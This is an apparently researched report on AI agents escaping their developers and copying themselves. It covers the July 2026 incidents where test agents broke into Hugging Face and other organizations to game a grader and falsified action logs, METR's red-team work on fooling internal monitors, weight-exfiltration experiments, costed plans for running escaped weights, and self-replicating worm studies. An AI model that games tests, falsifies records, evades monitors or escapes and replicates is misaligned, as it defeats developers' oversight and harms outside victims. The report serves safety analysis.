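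To clean up, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages, and OpenAI rebuilt the compromised cluster. By 23 July, staff reported that every workload using that family of models was off. On 29 July, the company shut down one more version that was still running. Nothing suggests that this version was hiding or doing harm, but OpenAI had missed it on its own machines, where the company could inspect and shut down anything.

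### What the agents were after

The agents were trying to pass the test. Many already had the answer but assumed that a grader would check whether they had got it in the approved way. They were looking for something at Hugging Face that would show how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the answer days earlier.

Wijk and colleagues had AI tools label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. Agents could have several reasons:

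| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check the labels carefully, but the pattern fits the rest of the evidence, and self-preservation isn't on the list. Some agents even volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances or crash their own runs, because the results would help others. This is strong evidence that individual agents were not trying to stay alive, but a group whose members will sacrifice themselves for a shared goal could be harder to stop.

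The third row bears on whether almost any goal gives an AI a reason to expand. Unlike the imagined AI that fetches a quart of milk and stops, these agents never reached their goal. In the meantime, many of them collected access that might be useful later, and OpenAI says that some stopped thinking about their own tasks altogether. So a narrow goal can lead to a good deal of expansion if the agent can't reach it. But the expansion had limits. One agent that had directed much of the research into cheating seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once its helpers found no link between the company's servers and the test.

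The agents rarely tried to hide from people. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified the record of their own actions, but these were small trials of a way to fool the automated grader. However, no agent warned anyone, even though hundreds had the chance, including some that had refused to join in. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human. This is evidence against the hope that one copy would inform on the rest.

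### The other incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reported that the company's Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations. The models did not need to break out of their test environment, because a set-up mistake had left internet access open. Their instructions said there was no access, and they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise.

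In one case, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour before the public registry's security tools removed it. In another, an older model kept attacking after it recognized that its target was real. The newest of the three models stopped when it reached that conclusion. Anthropic says that none of the models copied itself to an outside system or deliberately tried to escape. Anthropic was able to contact two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything.

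In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and, Infosecurity Magazine reports, found no more. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. But its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), from the end of August, also blames the models' recklessness and their motivated reasoning about whether the targets were real.

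The third organization was the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests with open internet access and some safety filters off to see how people might misuse a model. According to the institute's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), agents directed unsanctioned activity at real people and organizations from 25 to 28 July. The attempts failed and caused no known harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

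This is a borderline escape, because the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access and, as Pinsent Masons notes, did not tell them what they must not do with it. But the institute's staff had not expected anything so severe, and Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes their finding of "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours". The activity began four days after OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The institute noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, then ended the tests.

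The operators' delays varied enormously:

| Incident | Began | Operator noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 8 July | 19 July | 11 days |
| Anthropic's first three | April at the earliest | 24 July | about three months for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August or September | six months or more |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |

OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or tests a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring probably matters more than the time limit, because nearly all the delay in July came before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate.

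### Whether the boundaries held

The optimistic reading is that every one of these escapes stayed limited and ended. No model weights seem to have left a developer, and no reported damage comes near the level of a Bounded loss of control in Apollo's taxonomy. Hugging Face removed the agents within about two days without knowing whose they were, and OpenAI began shutting down its tests within about a day of the alert. The conditions were also unusually favourable to escape, because the models had their safeguards switched off and were working on hacking tasks, some of which were impossible. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software its customers get, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

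A pessimist would reply that the boundary between the two companies was among the first things to fail. The agents were inside Hugging Face for days before their maker noticed, and two of Anthropic's victims learned of the break-ins only when Anthropic told them. The activity in July ended partly because of an unexplained mass shutdown, and after that the agents did little to avoid being switched off. They were pursuing a test score, whereas an AI that wanted to survive would have had 11 days on the internet to prepare.

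The pessimist has the stronger case on whether AI systems can get out of one organization and into another. The agents were trying hard to do both, so their success is real evidence about the defences. Their failure to last is much weaker evidence, because they weren't trying to survive, and their activity would have ended whether the defences against survival were good or bad. Still, the events of July don't show that an AI more determined to survive would have lasted, since nobody has seen one try.

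None of these incidents went beyond an escape. OpenAI could have halted its agents at any time in those 11 days but didn't know that it should. Regaining control would have become difficult only if the agents had stopped depending on OpenAI's machines, which would have required a copy of the weights somewhere else and enough hardware to run it.

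## What an AI needs from the organization it escapes

OpenAI's agents could spend 11 days on the internet in July because OpenAI was running them the whole time. The company owned the chips, paid for the electricity, built the software that turned a model into an agent and employed the people who replaced broken parts. To keep running without its developer, an AI would need substitutes for all of these. If it can't replace something, it remains dependent on machines that people know about and can switch off.

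### Staying on the company's machines

An AI that runs without permission on its developer's machines has working credentials and the best hardware it will probably ever have, but the developer can switch it off. Once an AI's weights are outside the company, the developer can no longer stop it, but the AI has to find chips, money and someone to do physical work such as connecting hardware.

METR studied unauthorized AI runs inside companies for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies use them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents at these companies plausibly had both the skill and a reason to set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working on their own and no human has approved it or knows about it. They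 could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running despite a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

*Landmark new METR report* (2026), a podcast episode from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, describes how METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a hostile Claude. Rein found that the usual way of setting up long cloud jobs could let an AI start a small, unmonitored cluster with room for about one copy of a frontier model. He guessed that Anthropic would catch a misaligned Claude within days, or at most weeks, if it tried to do anything that mattered.

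Rein could disable or fool Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. But METR points out that the monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they had also covered Rein's notes, and current models have to do their hardest thinking in writing, where a monitor can read it. The models were also bad at judging which evasions would work. Rein compiled 16 that worked and 16 that didn't, and the best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart.

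METR had in mind a fairly mundane motive, which was to get more computing power for finishing a task. Developers usually limit how much an agent can use, and an agent that has learned to finish tasks by any available means can gain by finding more. METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

The July incident fits these findings quite well. OpenAI had launched those agents itself, so they weren't a rogue deployment in METR's sense, but they went unnoticed for days and then didn't survive an investigation. Investigators have a big advantage inside a company because the company holds the cloud logs, the billing records and the off switch.

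The company loses that advantage only if it loses the weights. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic and OpenAI require two people to approve any access to weights. As of May, Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and 80,000 Hours knew of no such protection at Meta, xAI or DeepSeek.

### Hardware to run the weights

Wijk, in *All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies*, a collection of forum posts, worked out whether a very large model could run on rented servers with an ordinary data-centre network between them. The example dates from 2024 and uses the H100, an NVIDIA chip released in 2023. The price tracker *NVIDIA H100 SXM rental price per hour* (2026) lists it with 80 gigabytes of memory. The calculation has four steps:

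1. **Memory.** A model of 10 terabytes, stored at one byte per parameter, has 10 trillion parameters. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so 16 servers could just hold the weights. Wijk assumes 20, which leaves nearly 3 terabytes for the text the model is working on.
2. **Division of labour.** Each server holds a twentieth of the model's layers. Text passes through the servers in order, as on a production line. The weights stay put, and each server sends the next one only its intermediate result for each token (a word or piece of a word).
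3. **Traffic.** That result is a list of 32,768 numbers, which takes up about 32 kilobytes at one byte each. A link that carries 1 gigabyte per second can therefore pass on about 30,000 tokens a second. Wijk halves this to 15,000, since real networks rarely reach their maximum.
4. **Computation.** The model uses only a quarter of its parameters for any one token, and each of those takes two operations. That makes 5 trillion operations per token, or 250 billion per server. At 15,000 tokens a second, each server performs 3.75 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is 20–25% of what it can do.

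So the chips would be idle about three-quarters of the time because they would be waiting for the network, but the model would still run. If each agent writes 50 tokens a second, 15,000 tokens a second is enough for 300 agents. Wijk called the link speed "sort of borderline".

The distance between the servers matters too, because every token has to pass through all 20 in turn. Within one building the delay is negligible. If the servers were in 20 different cities, with a 20-millisecond delay from each to the next, a token would take at least 0.4 seconds and a 1,000-token answer nearly seven minutes. The AI could still work on many answers at once, but each would be slow.

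Hacking many computers would not necessarily give an escaped AI the hardware it needs to run. A commenter on *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication*, the 2024 post that started the discussion, suggested that an AI good at hacking might take over more than 90% of the internet, but most of those machines are poorly suited to running a large model. A model that needs 10 terabytes of memory would have to be spread over at least 1,250 phones with 8 gigabytes each. If each phone added a delay of 20 milliseconds, the model would produce one token every 25 seconds.

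The chips have improved since 2024. NVIDIA's B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so five or six servers could replace the original 20. NVIDIA's current platform, the Vera Rubin NVL72, puts 72 chips in one rack, with about 20 terabytes of memory in total. The model would fit in a single rack, so the slow link would no longer affect the calculation. The 10-terabyte model size is still a guess, because the companies with the strongest closed models rarely publish model sizes.

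Rents have not improved in the same way. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that figure, for one H100, from an index of completed rentals in mid-October, and a median advertised rate of $3.53. Amazon's cloud charged $5.97 for capacity that customers book and pay for in advance, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), which its publisher updated the same month. For the B300, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $10.85 at the end of November. Running the 10-terabyte model around the clock would then cost:

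| Hardware | Chips | Rent per hour | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100s at the completed-rental price | 160 | $438 | $3.8 million |
| H100s at the median advertised price | 160 | $565 | $4.9 million |
| H100s from Amazon | 160 | $955 | $8.4 million |
| B300s | 40–48 | $434–521 | $3.8–4.6 million |

An AI using the newer chips needs far fewer machines but pays about the same rent. Those chips do more work per hour, so each token costs less, but that doesn't help an AI that can't afford the first hour's rent.

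Even an escaped AI that can pay may find no GPUs to rent. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the price of one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that on-demand GPUs of every type had sold out. Such a shortage may pass. Hardware limits seem unlikely to stop an escaped AI from running at all, but they could easily keep its operation small. Wijk argued similarly in 2024 that people could limit the scale of rogue AI operations even if shutting them all down was hard.

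### Scaffolding, data and credentials

Scaffolding is the easiest thing to replace, because it is software and AI models are good at writing software. On MirrorCode, a benchmark from METR and the research group Epoch AI, agents recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours. A run on one of the largest tasks lasted 19 days with no human involvement and cost $2,600. An AI that can do this could presumably build its own tools and memory for a few thousand dollars. It would need some scaffolding to start, but many versions are publicly available.

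An escaped AI would keep most of what it learned in training, because that is stored in its weights. The data it would mainly lack is the company's private files and the material needed to train a new model.

Credentials are harder to replace permanently because their owner can cancel them, but the owner can take weeks to notice a theft. METR (2026) reports that in March 2026, outside attackers stole a key that let them use publicly available AI models on METR's account. They used about $600,000 worth in three weeks before METR recognized that the extra traffic wasn't from its own testing. METR was used to heavy traffic and strange error messages, and the models' developer had granted the credits for free, so there was no bill to check and no spending limit.

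That theft came to about $1,200 an hour, nearly three times the cheapest rent for the 160 H100s. However, a stolen key of this kind only gives access to someone else's model, and the provider filters and logs its use. An escaped AI could use such keys to get work done cheaply, but it would still need hardware to run its own weights.

It is hard to say whether credentials are getting easier to steal, because attackers and defenders are both automating. METR added spending alerts where it could and began monitoring for unusual use of its keys. In May, attackers returned and probed its public systems, making heavy use of AI agents to look for weaknesses, but they got no private data.

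### Money

The 2024 post on autonomous replication treats money as the main constraint. If a chip rents for $1 an hour and the AI can reliably earn more than that, it can pay for itself and then for copies. Suppose the copies spend everything they earn each month on renting chips for the next month's copies. The number of copies is then multiplied each month by e/c, where e is what a copy earns in a month and c is what it costs to run for a month. If e/c is 1.2, the number of copies doubles in about four months, and if it is 0.9, the number halves in under seven months.

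A commenter on *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication* gives a reason to expect a ratio close to 1. If agents can earn more than their computing costs, companies will run the same kind of agent legally and keep the profit. They will keep adding agents until the price of AI services falls, or the price of chips rises, enough to remove the margin. A rogue AI would face the same prices and also have to pay for false identities and middlemen, so it would lose money.

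The argument holds for legal work done by a model that others can also use. It is weaker for crime, where law-abiding companies don't compete, and for an AI that is better than anything on the market. It is also weaker for an AI running on stolen chips, because it doesn't have to rent them.

Agents were not good at making money in the spring of 2026. METR gave Claude Opus 4.7 internet access and $5,000 for four days and told it to make as much money as possible. 80,000 Hours reports that it made nothing across four runs. Four days is a short time to start a business, and many people would have made nothing too. But renting hardware for the 10-terabyte model for four days would cost about $42,000 at the cheapest rate above, so the $5,000 would have run out in less than half a day. This obstacle is probably shrinking, because AI companies are trying to sell agents that can earn money.

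### Operators and maintenance

Someone also has to keep the machines working. SemiAnalysis' *100,000 H100 Clusters* describes high component failure rates in very large clusters, especially in networking. Patel and Nishball's *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (2025) lists unreliability among the issues with a newer generation of NVIDIA hardware.

A small installation needs much less maintenance than a large one. If each chip fails on average once in five years, a cluster of 100,000 chips has about 55 failures a day and needs a permanent repair staff. A cluster of 160 has a failure about every 11 days, so it needs only occasional visits from a technician. If the AI rents its servers, the cloud company handles the repairs.

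Some of these jobs still need a person on site. *8x DGX Spark Cluster Build Report* describes a user's eight linked desktop AI machines, whose connection ran at a fraction of its proper speed after a cable swap until a reboot fixed it. An AI could order the reboot remotely, but it would have to hire someone to swap the cable. That person wouldn't need to know who the customer was. An AI will depend on people for such work until robots can do it, though hiring them seems cheap.

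Human operators also supply judgement, which may be harder to buy. METR found agents markedly weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent than at tasks where they could easily check their progress. 80,000 Hours describes an AI that Andon Labs put in charge of a shop in San Francisco. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale, and its scheduling mistakes closed the shop for three days. People at the shop could notice these mistakes, but a rogue AI that made similar ones with its rent or its false papers might stop existing, although better models will make fewer of them.

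### The means to train a successor

An AI that only keeps itself running will fall behind, because AI companies keep training better models. Another commenter on the 2024 post argues that a rogue AI would have to improve as fast as the leading companies' models with far less computing power, while hiding from law enforcement.

SemiAnalysis estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2.15 × 10²⁵ operations on about 20,000 A100s (the H100's predecessor) over 90 to 100 days. At the chip speeds given in its article, the 160 H100s that could run a 10-terabyte model would need about ten years to repeat that training at the same efficiency, and the resulting model would already have been obsolete when the AI started training it.

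Better methods have reduced the cost of training. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). At October's price for completed H100 rentals, that many chips would cost about $135,000 a day, or $8 million for a two-month run. A successful criminal group could afford this. Cheaper training makes it easier to train a successor, but not a competitive one, because legitimate developers benefit from the same savings and spend vastly more.

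The AI could get around the problem by improving its scaffolding or by adjusting existing weights with a little extra training, which takes far fewer resources than training a new model from scratch. One reply to the 2024 post suggests that it could steal the companies' progress, though it would have to break into a well-guarded place again. Another points out that if companies agreed to slow down, rogue AI systems might keep going and could catch up.

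An AI that cares about what its successors are like may do better by staying inside its developer than by escaping. Agents already do significant engineering work at AI companies, so it might influence its successor's training while doing its assigned job, on hardware no escaped AI could afford.

### Models that nobody has to steal

This section has so far assumed that the AI must take its own weights with it. But some developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can download and run. The best of these open-weight models are some months behind the best closed models. If that gap stays roughly the same, open-weight models will be able to do whatever a leading company's model can do today some months from now.

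A model with publicly released weights needs no two-person approval to reach the outside world, and nobody can recall it. *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication* argues that by the time such a model can earn enough money to keep itself running and adapt to avoid detection, copies would already be on file-sharing networks, so even rebooting every cloud provider wouldn't help because someone could download the model and start it again.

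Open-weight models also tend to need less hardware. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters and uses 55 billion of them for each token. Stored at half a byte per parameter, its weights take up about 275 gigabytes, so they fit on a single server of eight H100s, which rents for about $22 an hour. One forum user ran it on eight desktop machines, which would fit under a desk or two. In another forum thread, *Why 273 GB/s?*, a user listed that type of machine at about $3,000, so eight would cost about $24,000, plus the network equipment.

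The AI might then have no organization to escape from. A person could download a model, give it tools and tell it to copy itself as widely as possible, the case that most worries the 2024 post's author. An AI that had escaped from a company could also use open-weight models for routine work and run its own weights only for difficult decisions. But it couldn't assume that those models shared its goals, and might have to retrain them.

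Open weights also help defenders, who can study the same model in advance and use stronger closed models against it. An AI that depends on published weights will survive more easily than one that has to steal a 10-terabyte file, but it starts out less capable than the models used against it and has no obvious way to catch up.

### What is enough to survive locally

Gruetzemacher groups the infrastructure that an advanced AI needs into five "survival dependencies": data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production facilities, and power generation and distribution. An AI needs all five to function globally, but only some of them to survive in one place or region. Gruetzemacher doesn't say which.

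No single resource is enough to keep an escaped AI running, since a data centre does nothing without electricity and a power station can't run a model. But the AI may need to control only one resource if it can buy the others. An AI in control of a data centre can buy electricity from a grid that other people run, and can hire people in place of robots. That makes a data centre the best candidate for what the AI needs to control, though with open-weight models a few desktop machines might be enough. The AI can keep running without a network connection, but it can't earn money or affect much outside the building.

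What it needs also depends on how long it has to last:

| To keep running for | An AI needs at least |
|---|---|
| Hours or days | Computers and a backup generator |
| Months | Mains electricity or fuel deliveries, and some repairs |
| Years | Replacement chips, so money and a willing supplier |
| Indefinitely, with no help from outsiders | Chip factories, power stations, and robots or loyal people |

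An AI that has escaped from a company will probably fit one of the first three rows of the table, and each of its suppliers could cut it off if they knew whom they were supplying. Gruetzemacher warns that shutting down data centres and networks contains an AI only if it depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach, and that an AI spread across consumer devices might not. It is also unclear whether anyone could find it there.

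A country whose government takes orders from an AI comes closest to the last row. It has power stations, data centres, networks and millions of workers. Very few countries can make advanced chips, though, so most would depend on imports. Foreign governments could refuse to sell them, which would immediately stop the AI from adding hardware, but the chips it already had would keep working for years.

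## How well AI systems can copy themselves to new machines

An escaped AI would not have to rent hardware if it could install working copies of itself on other people's machines, which researchers call self-replication. To do this, the AI has to gain access to a new machine, move its weights and scaffolding there, start a working copy, and have that copy repeat the process on another machine.

Failure at any one step ends the process. Suppose an AI succeeds 95% of the time at each of three steps and 10% of the time at the fourth. It then completes all four about 9% of the time. Perfecting the three strong steps would raise that only to 10%, but raising the success rate at the weak step to 50% would raise it to about 43%. Skill at hacking alone is therefore weak evidence of whether an AI can replicate.

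Early research looked at these abilities piecemeal. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, in the evaluations team that later became METR, used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for an agent's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and cope with new challenges in the wild. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which split replication into obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, installing them on other hardware and staying there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of RepliBench's 20 task families. That threshold is fairly low, since a 7% success rate per try would meet it. RepliBench also scored each task separately, so it couldn't show whether a model could complete the whole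 sequence.

### The Palisade study

Air and colleagues, at the AI safety organization Palisade Research, tested the steps together in May 2026. Each run used two isolated computing environments on a server with GPUs. An agent in the first had instructions to take over the second and set up a complete working model there. The second ran a web application with one deliberate flaw, and the agent had to find it on its own. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests. The researchers ran over 1,000 experiments.

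The open-weight models were from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and they copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models couldn't do that, because their weights stay on their developers' servers. They copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B instead, a model with 122 billion parameters that takes up about 119 gigabytes. These are the results against the first target, leaving out runs in which the agent refused the task:

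| Agent | Runs | Took control of the target | Moved the weights | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 97% | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 96% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 94% | 81% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 64% | 19% | 19% |
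| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 56% | 33% |

GPT-5 took control of the target in 96% of its runs but never produced a working copy. Claude Opus 4.5 always got in and usually managed to start the software that runs the model, but only 6 of the 26 copies it started answered requests, compared with 29 of 34 for Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.5 had matched Opus 4.6 at this last step alone, its overall success rate would have risen from 16% to about 60%. So a model can go from poor to good at replication within months without getting better at hacking.

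The 81% rate for Opus 4.6 applies only to the first copy. Opus produced a working Qwen rather than a second Opus, and that Qwen would have to attack the next machine. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of its runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% at the third stage, where the flaws were different.

The table understates the effect of refusals because its success rates exclude runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs against the first target, and counting those as failures would cut its success rate from 19% to 7%. GPT-5.4's would fall from 33% to 15%. In a chain, a copy that refuses makes no further copies. But refusals depended a good deal on how the researchers worded the request, and anyone who has a model's weights can train it not to refuse.

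### Four machines on three continents

In most of the later-stage runs, the researchers saved a successful copy and restarted it against a new target themselves. To see whether the chain could run unaided, they launched Qwen3.6-27B once, with a single prompt, on a rented machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States, installed a working copy of itself and passed on the prompt. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the Finnish copy to one in India. Each target had a different security flaw. The sequence took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers ended it there, although the last copy was working and could have continued.

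Air and colleagues believe they are the first to show a model break into a machine and transfer its own weights in full at each stage. As a single demonstration, though, it doesn't establish how often such a chain would succeed. If every copy had one attempt and a one-in-three chance, as in the main tests, about one chain in 27 would get through three stages. Copies that could make ten attempts each would nearly always get through, provided nobody noticed the failures. (Palisade offers a simulator for trying out such assumptions.)

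The researchers had also done some of the work in advance by placing each next target at an address the agent already knew and giving every target a GPU big enough to run the model.

### What security experts object to

Air and colleagues concede that their targets were easy. None had the intrusion detection or other layers of defence that a real company would have, and each application exposed login details that real applications rarely leave accessible. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs, but they didn't test this.

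In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, calls the self-replication experiment a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. He says that a full language model is much harder to copy than a small worm (malware that spreads from computer to computer), and that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself at present. Other objections in the article are that the researchers told the models to replicate, that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored network would look suspicious, and that criminals who use AI agents are a more immediate worry than AI acting on its own.

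There is little disagreement about criminals, because Palisade's paper also discusses people deliberately releasing such agents. On detection, Air and colleagues reply that large transfers and new AI servers are routine wherever people work with AI, and that the agents moved the weights in several ways. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while the median company takes 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 industry report they cite. OpenAI's 11 days in July were therefore about typical. The reply seems fair for the machines in question, since people who own powerful GPUs tend to move big files.

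Palisade argues that size is becoming less of an obstacle because capable models are shrinking and GPU servers are becoming more common. That is true, but it doesn't make copying easier for the strongest model at any given time. Sending the 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 16 minutes. A 10-terabyte model would take 22 hours and would need far more hardware at the other end.

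### A worm on a test network

A worm that runs on an AI model can spread to cheap devices that can't hold the model's weights. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm, built mainly at the University of Toronto, that installs its open-weight model only on machines with a GPU. On other machines it installs just the scaffolding, which sends queries to a machine that has the model. The worm also generates a new attack for each machine, whereas an ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks and can be stopped by patching the flaws they exploit.

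The researchers released the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company network. On average it took control of 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original. Individual attempts to take control of a machine succeeded only 44% of the time, but other copies retried the difficult machines. Once in control, the worm installed itself 88% of the time. It used purpose-built installation tools, which the researchers provided because the model made so many mistakes setting up its own software.

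Guan and colleagues also included three machines with flaws that became public only after the model was trained. The worm could look up the public advisories, and it succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. Companies often take weeks to install a patch, so a worm that can use a new advisory within days would find many unpatched machines.

As with Palisade's targets, every machine had at least one planted flaw and none had active defences. A limitation more relevant to replication is that the model never ran on the captured machines in the 15 main runs. The team had only 30 GPUs, so it ran the model for all the copies on a shared pool outside the test network. In a separate test with real GPUs attached, the worm installed the model and started a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts.

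Guan and colleagues argue that the shared pool didn't inflate the worm's spread, because a real worm could fall back on GPUs it had captured earlier. But that holds only while the worm keeps those GPUs. Nobody in the experiment tried to take them away, and a defender who found all the GPU machines would leave the other copies without a model.

### Replication without a data centre

Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) have since tried much cheaper hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, they report that a 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. They also split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 each (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). The split model ran at 0.39 tokens per second, so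 a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes.

In another test, an AI worm had to spread across a network of eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model in the test that could complete every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models managed many of the steps but made mistakes when carrying them out in sequence. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the historical rate. They expect a worm based on such a small model to take days to double in number.

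The machines required no login, so the test largely skipped the first step. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) adds that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it. Like Opus 4.6, GLM-5.2 installed a different model, not itself. Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, complained that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still failed to show what its headline claimed.

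Kurtzer is right that nobody in this study saw a small model replicate from start to finish. But trouble with stringing steps together can disappear quickly, as it did between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and fixing it may not even require a new model. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

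### Whether an AI would try

In all of these experiments, people told the AI to spread. Air and colleagues distinguish between whether a system can replicate if it tries (capability) and whether it tries (propensity), and they measured only capability. They cite a December 2025 report in which the AI Security Institute found no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even though success on its replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. There is also no sign that any of the agents in the July incidents used its access to install a copy of itself.

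Other experiments have created conditions that prompt such attempts. In one that Air and colleagues cite, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given a chance to send its weights elsewhere, it did so in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. In another, more than half of the models attempted to copy themselves when they had access to a computing cluster and their work put them under pressure. The second result is perhaps more worrying because it doesn't depend on the prospect of retraining, and an agent may make copies simply because they help it finish a job.

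These results come from staged tests, some of them on old models, so we can't use them to estimate how often a current model would try to replicate in ordinary use. That frequency matters less for open-weight models, because a person can simply tell the model to replicate. It matters most for the leading companies' closed models, but none of these studies tested whether those models could copy themselves. The closest case was Opus 4.6, which did not copy its own weights.

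The premise that software can be copied quickly and easily is therefore well supported for models of up to about 120 billion parameters on undefended machines with suitable chips. An escaped frontier model could probably spread such small models today. It is doubtful that this would count as the model copying itself, because the copies would be less capable and might not share its goals. To copy itself, it would have to get its own much larger weights past active defences and onto hardware that few organizations own, and none of these experiments tested that combination.

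## When spread dies out, settles or takes over: models from epidemics and invasive species

An AI that can copy itself will become more common only if copies appear faster than people find and delete them. Epidemiologists have a simple model that compares similar rates for an infection and gives a sharp condition for whether it dies out. Ecologists who study invasive species also have ideas about why small populations fail and large ones are hard to remove.

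### The threshold

In the simplest model that fits the problem, a machine can catch the infection again after someone has cleaned it. Epidemiologists call this the SIS model, for susceptible-infected-susceptible. Let x be the share of vulnerable machines that run a copy of the rogue AI. The model has two rates:

- b is the number of machines that one copy would take over each week if all the others were still free.
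- g is the rate at which defenders remove copies, so that a copy lasts 1/g weeks on average.

As the AI spreads, more of its attempts land on machines it already has, so each copy captures only b(1 − x) new machines a week. The share therefore changes at the rate

dx/dt = bx(1 − x) − gx.

While the AI is rare, 1 − x is close to 1, so its share x grows if b is larger than g. Each copy then makes about b new copies a week for an average of 1/g weeks, or b/g in its lifetime. This ratio is the reproduction number, R0. If R0 is below 1, the AI dies out. If R0 is above 1, its share grows until b(1 − x) = g, which gives x = 1 − 1/R0.

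Suppose each copy takes over 1.5 machines a week and lasts a week. R0 is then 1.5, and the infection settles at one third of the machines. If the share drops to a fifth, each copy produces 1.2 more before defenders remove it, so the share rises again. If the share jumps to a half, each copy produces only 0.75, so the share falls. But if defenders double the removal rate, R0 drops to 0.75 and the infection disappears rather than just shrinking by half.

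Defenders can also secure machines in advance. If they permanently protect a share v of them, the reproduction number falls to R0(1 − v), so they need to protect more than 1 − 1/R0 of the machines for the spread to die out. That threshold is one third if R0 is 1.5 and 90% if R0 is 10.

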